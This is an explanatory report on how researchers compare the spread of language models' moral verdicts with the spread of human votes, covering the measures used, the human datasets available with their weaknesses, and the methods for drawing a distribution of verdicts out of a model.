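# How closely language models match the spread of human moral judgments

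## What is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. If someone describes an act and asks whether it was wrong, the model will usually give a verdict. People often disagree about such questions. For some years researchers mostly checked whether a model gave the verdict that most people gave. More recently they have begun to compare the spread of people's verdicts on a case with the spread of the model's. This is harder to set up than it sounds because "spread" can mean several things, both for people and for models.

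*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) includes a case from an online advice forum. The narrator's brother has got into graduate school and wants help with the cost. The narrator can afford it but has two children, and asks whether it is okay not to pay. One could reasonably argue that a parent owes more to their children than to a brother, or that a chance like this comes once in a lifetime and paying would set the children a good example.

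Now suppose that 100 people vote, and that 60 call the refusal acceptable and 40 call it unacceptable. (These numbers are invented, as are the other votes on this dilemma below.)

### From a vote to a distribution

The usual shortcut is to record only the majority verdict, so a case with 40 dissenters is simply labeled "acceptable". A case decided by 98 votes to 2 would get the same label, and anyone who reads only the labels can't tell the two apart.

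The shortcut also penalises a model for accurately predicting how people vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, which examines calibration, or how closely a program's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. A predictor that matched the vote on the brother's case exactly would put 60% on "acceptable". Because the label is also "acceptable", the predictor would count as fully correct and look underconfident by 40 points. Baan and colleagues measured the effect on a set of sentence pairs, each with 100 human votes on whether the second sentence follows from the first. A perfect predictor of the vote had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. Those votes were about language rather than morals, but the same arithmetic applies to moral judgments.

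The remedy is to keep the shares. The *verdict distribution* for a case is the share of answers that fall on each possible verdict. If *N* people voted, then

P(acceptable) = (number of "acceptable" votes) / *N*,

and likewise for "unacceptable". Here the distribution is 0.60 and 0.40. The *consensus* on the case is the larger of the two, 0.60. With two verdicts it can't fall below 0.5 (an even split) or rise above 1.0 (unanimity). Some researchers count from the other end: Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, use the minority's share, which runs from 0 to 0.5 and would be 0.40 here.

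A *contested case* is one with low consensus, but there is no agreed cut-off. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) treats a case as controversial when agreement is below 75%. Russo and colleagues sort their cases into five bands of consensus without setting a cut-off. The brother's case is contested under any reasonable cut-off.

A model can also have a verdict distribution. Suppose a researcher puts the brother's case to a model 100 times and gets "acceptable" 95 times. The model agrees with the majority, so it would get a perfect score on a test that compared only the most common verdicts. But it is *overconfident* on this case, because its verdicts are much more concentrated than people's, with a share of "acceptable" that is 35 percentage points higher.

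The opposite fault is to be *falsely divided*, which means giving split answers on a case where people mostly agree. For example, if the story changed so that the narrator could pay only by falling behind on the rent, 97 people in 100 might call the refusal acceptable. A model that gives that answer only 65 times in 100 would be falsely divided.

Baan and colleagues subtract the entropy of the human distribution from the entropy of the model's. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and, for two verdicts, reaches 1 bit when they split evenly. A negative difference therefore means the model's answers are too concentrated, and a positive one means they are too spread out. The difference is 0.29 − 0.97 = −0.68 for the original story and 0.93 − 0.19 = +0.74 for the altered story.

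Entropy doesn't depend on which verdict is more common. A model that split 40 to 60 on the original story, with most of its answers "unacceptable", would have exactly the human entropy and a score of zero, even though most people gave the opposite verdict. The concentration of a model's verdicts and the way they lean therefore need separate checks.

### What a 60 to 40 vote can mean

Three quite different situations could produce the invented vote.

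In the first, there is disagreement in the population, because 60 people are sure that the refusal is acceptable and 40 are sure that it isn't. Each person would give the same answer if asked again next week.

In the second case, the split comes from doubt within each person. Each of the 100 people leans slightly towards "acceptable" and would give that answer about 60 times out of 100. If they were asked again next week, the total would be much the same, but many individuals would have changed their answer.

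In the third case, people disagree because the question was unclear. Suppose the story doesn't say whether the narrator had promised to pay. Some readers assume there was a promise and others assume there wasn't. They might all agree if the story told them.

A single round of voting can't distinguish these. Separating the first from the second requires asking the same people the same question more than once, as Boerstler and colleagues did. Their participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

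One of those choices divided people in nearly the same proportions as the invented vote. Patient A stood to gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents; patient B stood to gain 20 years, had one dependent, had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Patient A got 63% of the choices. On average, each participant made their own more frequent choice 86% of the time. That figure would have been 100% if everyone had been certain, and about 64% if everyone had chosen at random with the same 63% chance of picking patient A. Because it fell between the two, the split reflected both disagreement between people and doubt within them. The variance of a 63 to 37 vote is 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23, and the variance within a person, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.10. By this rough estimate, a little under half of the spread came from individuals varying in their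 own choices.

Doubt and disagreement also tend to occur together. On the three choices that almost everyone decided the same way, people gave the same answer again more than 99% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which 404 people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. A changed answer isn't always a sign of doubt, since the person may have been tired or may have reconsidered and adopted a different view. But Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that went against their own usual choice, and changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly equal in priority. These patterns suggest close decisions more than carelessness.

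There is a cheaper but cruder way to look for doubt, which is to read how people explain their votes. Chen and colleagues took 54,827 forum verdicts on 135 dilemmas and had a language model label each accompanying comment as certain or uncertain. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority usually sounded the more certain. Closer to an even split, either side could. So the size of the minority in the brother's case, 40%, would tell us little about which camp was surer of itself. (Sounding certain in a comment is also not the same as giving the same answer next week.)

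In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how moral and how confusing short scenarios were. Some of the scenarios, which came from an earlier study, were very odd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Moral ratings varied more for scenarios that people found more confusing, with a correlation of 0.38. A correlation of that size accounts for about 14% of the differences in spread between scenarios, so confusion can't explain most human disagreement, at least in scenarios like these.

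On the forum behind *SCRUPLES*, a collection of 32,000 real-life anecdotes (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), voters can answer that a story needs more information. About 2% of the judgments in a sample were of this kind. A researcher who keeps only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" judgments loses the evidence that some voters thought the story was incomplete.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical framework with a separate term for each of four sources of disagreement: ambiguity that makes an item hard for everybody, each person's view of the right answer, each person's steady habits (such as being generally lenient), and momentary lapses. A momentary lapse can't be distinguished from a settled opinion when each person votes only once, as in most of the human records that researchers compare with models. A model that reproduces a 60 to 40 split in such records has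 therefore matched the shares of votes, but not necessarily the mixture of conviction, doubt and confusion behind them.

### What a model's distribution can mean

The phrase "the model's distribution" is ambiguous too. It can mean how the model's own verdict varies when someone repeats the question, or the model's prediction of what people would say.

A researcher can measure the spread of a model's own answers by asking "Was the refusal acceptable?" many times and counting the answers, which can differ because a model normally picks each word partly at random. Russo and colleagues ask once for each human vote on the case. A researcher can get the model's estimate of the human spread by asking a question like "What percentage of people would call the refusal acceptable?", and one answer is enough.

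The spread of a model's own answers can differ greatly from the spread it predicts among people. A model might answer "acceptable" 97 times in 100 and then, when asked about people, predict that 62% of them would agree. If the true figure is close to 62%, the prediction is accurate, but the model's own answers greatly overstate the agreement among people. The two results are consistent, since a person with a firm opinion may also know that many others reject it.

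Some models' own verdicts vary very little. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged 2,939 forum dilemmas and were asked about the same dilemma more than once. The measure was again entropy, rescaled so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all the possible verdicts. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.06 and DeepSeek V3 0.16. These scores describe the models' own verdicts, not what the models would have predicted about people's.

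Dillion and colleagues asked each model for 500 separate moral ratings of each scenario, and also for an estimate of how people's ratings would be distributed. The estimates were generally closer to the human spread than the 500 ratings were. But for one model, Qwen-3-32B, the percentages it gave for each rating were further from people's than its repeated ratings were, by one of the three measures of distance. So good performance on either task is poor evidence of good performance on the other.

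A hybrid of these two approaches is to tell the model to answer as if it were some other person, and repeat. The model is still making a prediction about people, but it has to act out the prediction instead of stating it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how often a biased coin comes up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its probabilities of producing "heads" or "tails" did not match the odds it had just read, but it did much better when asked to state the odds. They found the same gap on survey questions about the views of particular groups. On a scale of distance where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible, GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.23 on average. Its answer probabilities when playing a member of the group were off by 0.55, which is worse than the 0.36 that would result from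 assuming every answer was equally popular.

A prediction that 50% of people will choose "acceptable" can mean that an even split is certain, or that everyone will choose the same verdict but the model can't predict which. Lourie and colleagues pointed this out and trained models to give a range of plausible shares instead of a single number, which distinguishes the two cases.

The other distinction is between giving varied verdicts and expressing indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on kidney choices like those above. Over 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient in 17% of their responses; for eight models the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6%. A further experiment added a third option, such as flipping a coin, which the models rarely took and people took more often. A model could in principle be humanlike in one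 respect but not the other, by giving varied verdicts without ever expressing indecision, or by choosing the coin flip every time.

### Who needs the comparison

Social scientists have started to use language models in place of survey respondents, for example to test a questionnaire before paying for real participants. If they only want to know how opinion divides, an accurate prediction is enough. If they want to analyse the answers of simulated individuals, the model's role-played answers must also vary as real people's do. Either approach can fail for people whom the model represents badly. A UMass news page (2026) quotes the researcher Zewail, who found that models portray people in less Western and less wealthy countries as less morally concerned than they are, and who advises against replacing human participants with models.

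The other group judges models as moral advisers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. For an adviser, the model's own verdict matters because the user reads it, and most users ask only once. If the model answers "acceptable" 95 times in 100 on the brother's case, nearly everyone who asks about it gets the same answer. If it splits 60 to 40, as the voters did, two users in five get the opposite answer from the other three, and none of them can tell from the verdict alone that the case is contested. Which of these is preferable is a separate question from how to measure them, and is left for later.

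## Choosing a record of human disagreement

A researcher who wants to see how people divide over a case like the brother's needs many people's verdicts on the same story. Few such records exist, and they differ in how many people voted on each case, who those people were and what question they were answering. They also differ in what their compilers discarded, which sometimes included the disagreement itself.

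### Votes from a forum

Two of the main records come from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum. People describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with an abbreviation for one of five verdicts: the author is wrong, the other person is wrong, everyone is wrong, no one is wrong, or the story needs more information.

Lourie and colleagues built SCRUPLES from posts made between November 2018 and April 2019. Their program removed deleted posts, moderators' messages and very short texts, then searched the comments for verdicts. It counted only direct replies to the post, which are more likely to be about the story and less likely to echo another commenter. Some posters edit their story after reading the replies, so the researchers used the original text, which a bot on the forum saves. The resulting dataset has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments. In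 a hand-checked sample, the program found 94% of the verdicts against the other person but only 78% of the requests for more information, so it undercounts these requests, which are the rarest class.

The totals work out at about 19 votes per anecdote, but the median is eight, because a few anecdotes have thousands. In one, the narrator says "Sorry, not interested" to a door-to-door salesperson and shuts the door. All seven votes blamed the salesperson. That is a consensus of 1.0, but if one reader in ten actually disagreed, seven voters would still be unanimous nearly half the time. (How far such small counts limit a comparison is a question for a later section.)

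The second part of SCRUPLES has 10,000 pairs of actions, each briefly described. In one pair, the actions are telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose the less ethical action in each pair. Five workers judged each pair, or ten if it was reserved for developing and testing models. The workers first had to pass a reliability check based on how well they agreed with one another, which could have excluded some honest dissenters. Lourie and colleagues matched the actions at random, so often neither is clearly worse, and a split vote may only mean that the question was odd.

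For 20 of these pairs, however, they collected answers from 1,000 more people. That is enough to estimate each share to within about three percentage points, which is far more precise than anything else in SCRUPLES.

Russo and colleagues went back to the same forum for their Moral Dilemma Dataset. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies, and reduced them to 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 votes. That is an average of exactly 32 votes per dilemma, or four times the SCRUPLES median. (They also give an average of 42 repliers per post for the full collection, but its totals come to about 30.)

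They kept only two of the five verdicts, counting "not the asshole" as acceptable and "you're the asshole" as unacceptable. By their count, these two made up 98.6% of all comments. In SCRUPLES, the same two account for only 84% of a sample of votes. The forum's users may have changed their habits in the years between the two datasets, or the two teams may have extracted the verdicts differently.

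Dropping the other verdicts can badly distort a single case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 voters blame the other person, 20 blame the narrator and 40 blame everyone. Sixty of the 100 voters think the narrator did wrong. If a researcher discards the "everyone" votes, only 20 of the remaining 60 do, and the majority verdict flips. The researcher could instead count "everyone is wrong" against the narrator and "no one is wrong" in the narrator's favour. On the SCRUPLES shares, the two methods give almost the same overall average, with about 35% of votes against the narrator. But a test of distributional fit compares individual cases, where the two methods can differ widely.

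It is also unclear which verdict is more common in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. In a 2025 preprint, Russo and colleagues reported that 63% of the verdicts favoured the narrator and 27% went against. The published version gives 27% in favour and 63% against, this time for the final 1,618 dilemmas. Neither version explains the remaining 10%. Filtering the dilemmas could have reversed the balance, but it would be a strange coincidence if it produced the same two numbers. An error in the published version seems more likely, especially as votes for the narrator outnumber votes against by 54 to 30 in SCRUPLES. The votes would need to be recounted before they could support a claim that models are more lenient than these voters.

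### Rewriting the stories

A language model's training data may include the forum's posts and comments. The model might then repeat the winning verdict from memory, so a good match with the voters would be weak evidence of how it judges new cases. Models also tend to side with the person telling the story. Russo and colleagues tried to reduce both problems by having GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's vocabulary and framing. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling resembled a post from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged.

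The retellings brought models' verdicts much closer to the voters' when more than 90% of voters condemned the narrator. In those cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell from over 0.35 on the original posts to 0.14 on the retellings. When more than 90% supported the narrator, it was 0.12 on both versions.

But the human voters read the original posts, which are first-person accounts by people hoping for support, while the models read third-person summaries. If the narrator's framing could sway a model, it may also have swayed the voters. Removing it only for the models could then create a mismatch unrelated to moral judgment.

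Russo and colleagues checked whether the retellings kept the meaning of the original posts. They recruited 100 people, chosen to be representative of the US census, and randomly assigned them to read either originals or retellings. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue was at stake, how many people the story involved and which action was in dispute. On each question, 86% to 92% of those who read retellings gave the answer most common among those who read originals. This is good evidence that the retellings kept the basic facts, but not that they would lead readers to the same verdicts, because no question covered whether the action was acceptable.

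In one published retelling, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a store rule she didn't know about, and her older sister, who is her supervisor, files a disciplinary report. The model is prompted to judge "the main actor", but readers can't tell from the retelling whether the cashier, the supervisor or another relative wrote the post. If the supervisor wrote it and the model judges the cashier, the human and model verdicts are about different people.

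The prompt also changed the forum's question, from whether the narrator was being an asshole to whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Plenty of behaviour is obnoxious without being immoral. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, avoided this problem by asking models the question in the forum's terms.

The filter also offers limited protection. It tests whether GPT-4o-mini recognises the style of a text, which doesn't show whether another model has memorised the case. It also removes 93% of the posts, leaving the ones that look least typical of the forum. According to the preprint, the posts were newer than the training data of the GPT models used. That is a better safeguard, but it stops working once developers train new models on newer text. The SCRUPLES posts are now at least seven years old, so current models may well have been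 trained on them.

The five consensus bands in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, contain 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 cases. Bands of fixed width would hardly ever fill so evenly unless someone picked cases to fill them, but the 7.2% filter already accounts for the whole reduction to 1,618 cases. Cutting a ranked list into five equal parts would give exactly these counts. If the bands were made this way, their printed limits can't all be right, and some cases in the lowest band could have a consensus above 0.6.

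Collecting new votes on a few hundred of the retellings, using the same question the models get, would resolve most of these doubts.

### Whose votes a forum collects

The forum has over 22 million members, but they aren't a cross-section of any country. Russo and colleagues note that they are people who spend time online and are comfortable discussing their private lives there. The forum is in English, and its norms are probably mostly Western and Anglo-American. (The people who checked the retellings were therefore more representative of the United States than the people whose votes the dataset records.)

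With about 30 direct replies per post, the record covers a very small share of members, those who chose to answer that story, perhaps because it annoyed them. Members who agree with an existing comment can also upvote it instead of writing their own. Neither dataset counts upvotes as verdicts, so both may understate support for the leading verdict.

Some people vote very often, so a few prolific commenters can influence the shares on many cases. This is a drawback when measuring a population's spread, though frequent voters are useful for studying individuals because they show how the same person judges many different cases. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) focuses on the 30 users who commented most on one collection of posts from the forum.

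Voters may also influence each other. Lourie and colleagues point out that users can see earlier comments before they respond, although the comments appear below the reply form. That placement may reduce the influence, but some people will scroll down first. If they tend to follow the crowd, a case that would have split 60 to 40 among independent voters might end up at 75 to 25. A model that answered 60 to 40 would then look too divided, even though it matched what people think on their own. If people comment mostly to contradict others, the votes would instead overstate disagreement. Comparing the earliest verdicts on each post with later ones could help detect such effects, though early commenters may be a different sort of person.

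Finally, every story comes from someone with a stake in it. The narrator who shut the door on the salesperson gives a friend's objection in half a sentence and leaves out the salesperson's side. This makes it harder to determine who was in the wrong, but it matters less for comparing models with people, as long as both judge the same account.

### Datasets without a usable split

Several of the best-known collections of moral judgments are of little use for measuring disagreement because their compilers wanted clear answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a set of over 130,000 examples meant to test whether models know basic, widely shared moral ideas. They took only forum posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They also paid workers to write scenarios, had other workers relabel them, and discarded those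 with low agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

A model that always gave the majority verdict would be within five percentage points of the human share on each of those forum posts, so even extreme overconfidence would barely show. The posts are good for detecting false division, though, because each has at least 100 votes, which leaves little doubt about how people judged it. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 stories on which forum users were split, to test whether a model can tell contested cases from clear ones.

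Researchers still remove disagreement when they are studying something else. Li and colleagues took 847 popular posts from the forum, used the single official verdict on each and left out the contested ones. That is reasonable for testing whether models are more lenient than the majority, but it leaves no spread of human judgments to compare with.

For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), workers read one-sentence situations and wrote rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then labelled the 292,000 rules in various ways, including how many people would probably agree with each. This "anticipated agreement" label is one worker's guess at how a vote would go, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement. Only some of the rules have labels from more than one worker. Asking a model to state proportions is the equivalent task, and if the model's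 estimate differs from the worker's, either could be wrong.

Combining such datasets doesn't help. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments from Social Chemistry 101, the commonsense part of ETHICS and other sources, which its compilers used to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions. They kept the judgments unchanged, so cases with one opinion still have only one, and the cases from ETHICS are still uncontroversial. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that even a model that learned this material well could only mimic the population that supplied it. Mimicry is the goal in a test of distributional fit, but it requires a definite population and enough votes per case to see how that population divides.

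MoralChoice, described by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), contains 687 "low-ambiguity" scenarios, where one of two actions is clearly preferable, and 680 "high-ambiguity" ones, where neither is. The labels depend on how the scenarios are constructed, not on how a crowd voted. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), a low-ambiguity scenario offers a favourable and an unfavourable action, and a high-ambiguity one offers two unfavourable actions.

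People can largely agree on a choice even when both options are bad. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a driver has hit a deer and can either leave it badly injured on the road or kill it to end its pain. It wouldn't be surprising if nine people in ten chose the same option. So a model that gives a firm answer to a high-ambiguity question isn't necessarily overconfident, and one would have to ask people the same question to find out.

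### Asking people directly

In paid studies, researchers can control who votes, and each person can answer without seeing anyone else's verdict. But these studies usually cover fewer cases or collect fewer votes on each.

Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, present UniMoral, which covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its dilemmas come partly from Reddit and partly from a language model that wrote variations on 16 scenarios from psychological tests. Participants chose between two actions, and for some of the dilemmas they also explained their choice and rated what had influenced it. They completed questionnaires about their moral and cultural values, gave demographic details and wrote a short description of themselves. A researcher can therefore ask not only how people split but what sort of person chose each action. (The published total of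 5,256 responses doesn't match the published counts per language, which add up to 8,784.)

UniMoral's weakness is that only three people judged each scenario in each language, so the consensus can only be two thirds or 1.0. When a population is evenly split, all three will still agree a quarter of the time. Pooling the languages gives 18 votes per scenario but mixes the populations the dataset was designed to compare. UniMoral is better suited to predicting individual choices, or to finding patterns across many scenarios, than to measuring the split on any one. Participants also said what they would do themselves, which isn't quite the same as judging whether someone else did wrong.

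Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, made the opposite trade-off. Their items vary one feature of a story at a time. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which means temporarily closing it to residents. The versions differ in whether the closure is a means to the improvement or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor acts or fails to stop a colleague. Each of the 80 items that people judged has 20 independent ratings of how permissible the behaviour was. But the items come from only ten scenarios, all with mild harms and benefits, so strong disagreement may be rare.

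Some studies collect judgments about reasons instead of verdicts. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), 612 people gave about 31,000 responses on 683 values, rights and duties that might be relevant to 100 situations. Each item got around 45 responses, enough for a usable estimate of the split. People agreed with the items 81% of the time, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups. But people who agree that a duty to family is relevant to the brother's case can still disagree about whether it was okay not to pay.

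*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) adds new human judgments to scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark and treats disagreement as meaningful rather than as error. To protect the participants, the researchers analyse the answers only in aggregate and don't try to infer anyone's religion, politics or culture. Those details would help explain why people disagree, but they could also be used to identify or stereotype participants.

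None of these studies supports a claim about what a whole population, such as Americans, thinks. That takes a survey whose organisers choose the population first, recruit a sample that resembles it, and usually give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Such surveys often have a thousand or more respondents per country, but they mostly ask about general kinds of behaviour, such as divorce or tax evasion, rather than a particular person's choice in a detailed story. A large sample is not necessarily representative. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving-car dilemmas, collected millions of answers, but only from people who chose to visit.

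The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out:

| Purpose | Record | Human answers per case | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the spread of verdicts on realistic stories | Moral Dilemma Dataset (Russo and colleagues) | 32 on average | People voted on the original posts, not the retellings |
| Train a model to predict how a forum will split | SCRUPLES anecdotes (Lourie and colleagues) | Median of 8 | Current models may have seen the posts |
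| Measure a few splits precisely | The 20 heavily annotated SCRUPLES pairs (Lourie and colleagues) | At least 1,000 | Random pairings can be odd |
| Detect false division | ETHICS forum posts (Hendrycks and colleagues) | At least 100 | Can't reveal overconfidence |
| See how one feature of a story changes judgments | Generated dilemmas (Fränken and colleagues) | 20 | Only ten scenarios, all mild |
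| Relate choices to language, values or background | UniMoral (Kumar and Jurgens) | 3 in each language | Too few to measure the split on one case |
| Compare views on which values matter | *Value Kaleidoscope* | About 45 per value, right or duty | Not verdicts on acts |
| See how models choose between two bad options | MoralChoice (Scherrer and colleagues) | Ambiguity set by design, not by vote | People may not be divided |
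| Describe a country's moral attitudes | A representative survey | Often 1,000 or more per country | Broad questions, little context |

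## Getting a distribution of verdicts out of a model

To compare a model with people's votes on a case, a researcher needs to get a share for each verdict from the model. The common methods for doing this measure different things, so they can give very different results for the same model and story.

### Reading the answer probabilities

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a prompt describes the brother's case and asks for only A (acceptable) or B (unacceptable), the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the start of the reply give a verdict distribution. If "A" has 0.93 and "B" has 0.05, dividing each by their sum gives about 95% and 5%. The remaining 0.02 belongs to other openings, such as "It depends". This remainder is worth reporting because a large one means the model was probably about to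 write something other than a verdict.

Reading the probabilities of the verdict tokens takes one query per case, but it requires access to those probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can see all of them. Most companies' interfaces return only a short list of the most likely tokens, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026). A short list is usually enough when there are only two possible verdicts. The method is poorly suited to models that reason before they answer, because the probabilities depend on the preceding reasoning, and one query shows only one line of reasoning.

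The main weakness of using answer probabilities is that they tend to concentrate on one option. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told three open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. The entropy of real people's answers averaged 0.77, while the entropy of the models' answer probabilities was between 0.17 and 0.51.

### Asking the same question many times

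Repeated sampling works through any interface, and with models that reason before answering. Each query has to start a new conversation, or the model's earlier answers will be part of its input. If the verdict is the first thing the model writes, each verdict's share of the answers will approach its probability as the sample grows, so the two methods measure the same thing. But sampling takes many queries to give a precise estimate. For a share near 60%, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way with twenty answers, and about 10 with a hundred.

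The counts also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its more likely tokens. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. A temperature of *T* raises the odds between two verdicts to the power 1/*T*. A model that favours "acceptable" by 4 to 1 at temperature 1 will favour it by 32 to 1 at 0.4, so an 80% share becomes 97%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used 0.4, which probably explains some of the very low spread it found in GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

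Raising the temperature spreads out a model's answers, but often not enough. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was evidently using the instruction. On some of their tests, the preferred answer was so much more probable that a 70 to 30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, while the interface allows at most 2.

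Jang and colleagues link the problem to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They measured error by total variation distance, which for two verdicts is the gap between the model's percentage and the target percentage for either one. On five simple targets, such as a fair coin, three small models averaged 0.19 to 0.20 before that training and 0.34 to 0.54 after it. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), further training removed 86% to 92% of a small model's excess error on international opinion questions, where the prompt listed the target percentages.

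A model that doesn't reproduce the voters' 70 to 30 split has failed at the task only if the prompt requested that split, so an overconfident model that was asked only for its own verdict hasn't failed.

### Asking for percentages

Getting stated proportions (the model's estimate of how people would split) requires no special access and can take only one query, though repeating the query is sensible. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) averages three replies. The prompt should name the population, since the forum's members may vote differently from a cross-section of Americans.

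The percentages a model states can be a poor predictor of its own answers. Liu and colleagues found that for 37% of the survey questions, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one with the highest answer probability.

Stated proportions also tend to be too even, which can inflate a model's score. Their entropy averaged 0.83 to 0.87 in the same study, compared with 0.77 for people. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how well one model's stated percentages matched their opinions, Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion happened to be nearly evenly spread, and so were the model's percentages. Similarly, a model that predicted a 55 to 45 split for every moral dilemma would score well on contested cases. Including some high-consensus cases would reveal the problem, because the model would score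 poorly on them.

### Why stating usually beats sampling

Meister and colleagues first found that models describe a distribution better than they produce one. Besides reading answer probabilities and asking for percentages, they asked models to write 30 answers in a row, as if from 30 members of a group. This takes one query instead of 30, but the answers aren't independent, because the model can adjust later answers to balance earlier ones. On the biased coin, the sequences were much closer to the right odds than the answer probabilities were.

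On survey questions and book preferences, all five models did best when they stated percentages. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.23 for stated percentages and 0.33 for sequences. This 44% increase was the largest of the five, and GPT-3.5's 9% was the smallest. Some of the increase is unavoidable, since even 30 perfect random draws would have an average error of 0.115, but that doesn't explain why it varies so much between models.

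Meister and colleagues also had people guess how various groups would answer. On two of the three sets of questions, the guesses had an average error of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the percentages GPT-4 stated. So the best model was slightly more accurate than typical human guesses, which are not an acceptable substitute for a survey.

The pattern has exceptions. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution, but models specially trained on behavioural data tended to be more accurate when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions.

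*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. Models had to predict how human labellers had divided over whether a post was hate speech, whether it expressed emotions of a certain kind, and which chatbot replies were more helpful. None of these tasks involved moral dilemmas. The emotion task was split into positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, which made five datasets in total. From each dataset, the researchers took 1,000 random items and 200 high-disagreement items, where the minority was between a third and a half of the labellers.

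The planned experiment had 60 settings, which combined five model sizes (8 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), three kinds of reasoning, prompts with or without worked examples, and stated or sampled answers. Sampling from the largest model was too expensive, which left 120 comparisons between stating and sampling across the datasets. Stated proportions were closer to the human split in 92.5% of these comparisons on the random items and 98.3% on the high-disagreement items.

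The comparison somewhat favored stated proportions, however. The sampling prompt asked the model ten times which label most people would choose. That question has one correct answer, so an ideal model would give it all ten times and show no disagreement. The result is a good reason not to use variation in such answers to estimate human disagreement. It is weaker evidence about how a model's own opinions vary, because the prompt didn't ask for them. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label, with stated proportions ahead in only 28% of comparisons.

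Ni and colleagues then used stated proportions to compare ordinary chat models with reasoning models, whose training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. On high-disagreement items, the reasoning models were closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On random items, they were closer in 62% of comparisons, but better at identifying which items people disagreed about in only 40%. Making them think for longer didn't reliably help.

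Telling ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons on high-disagreement items and 72% on random ones, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. On the divisive chatbot replies, for example, the instruction reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.20 in prompts without worked examples. Reasoning models averaged 0.24.

The researchers also read 40 cases where the largest reasoning model and its chat counterpart made very different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model predicted as if all labellers would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model accounted for their different backgrounds. Forum voters have no such guidelines, so it is unclear how far the result applies to moral dilemmas. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

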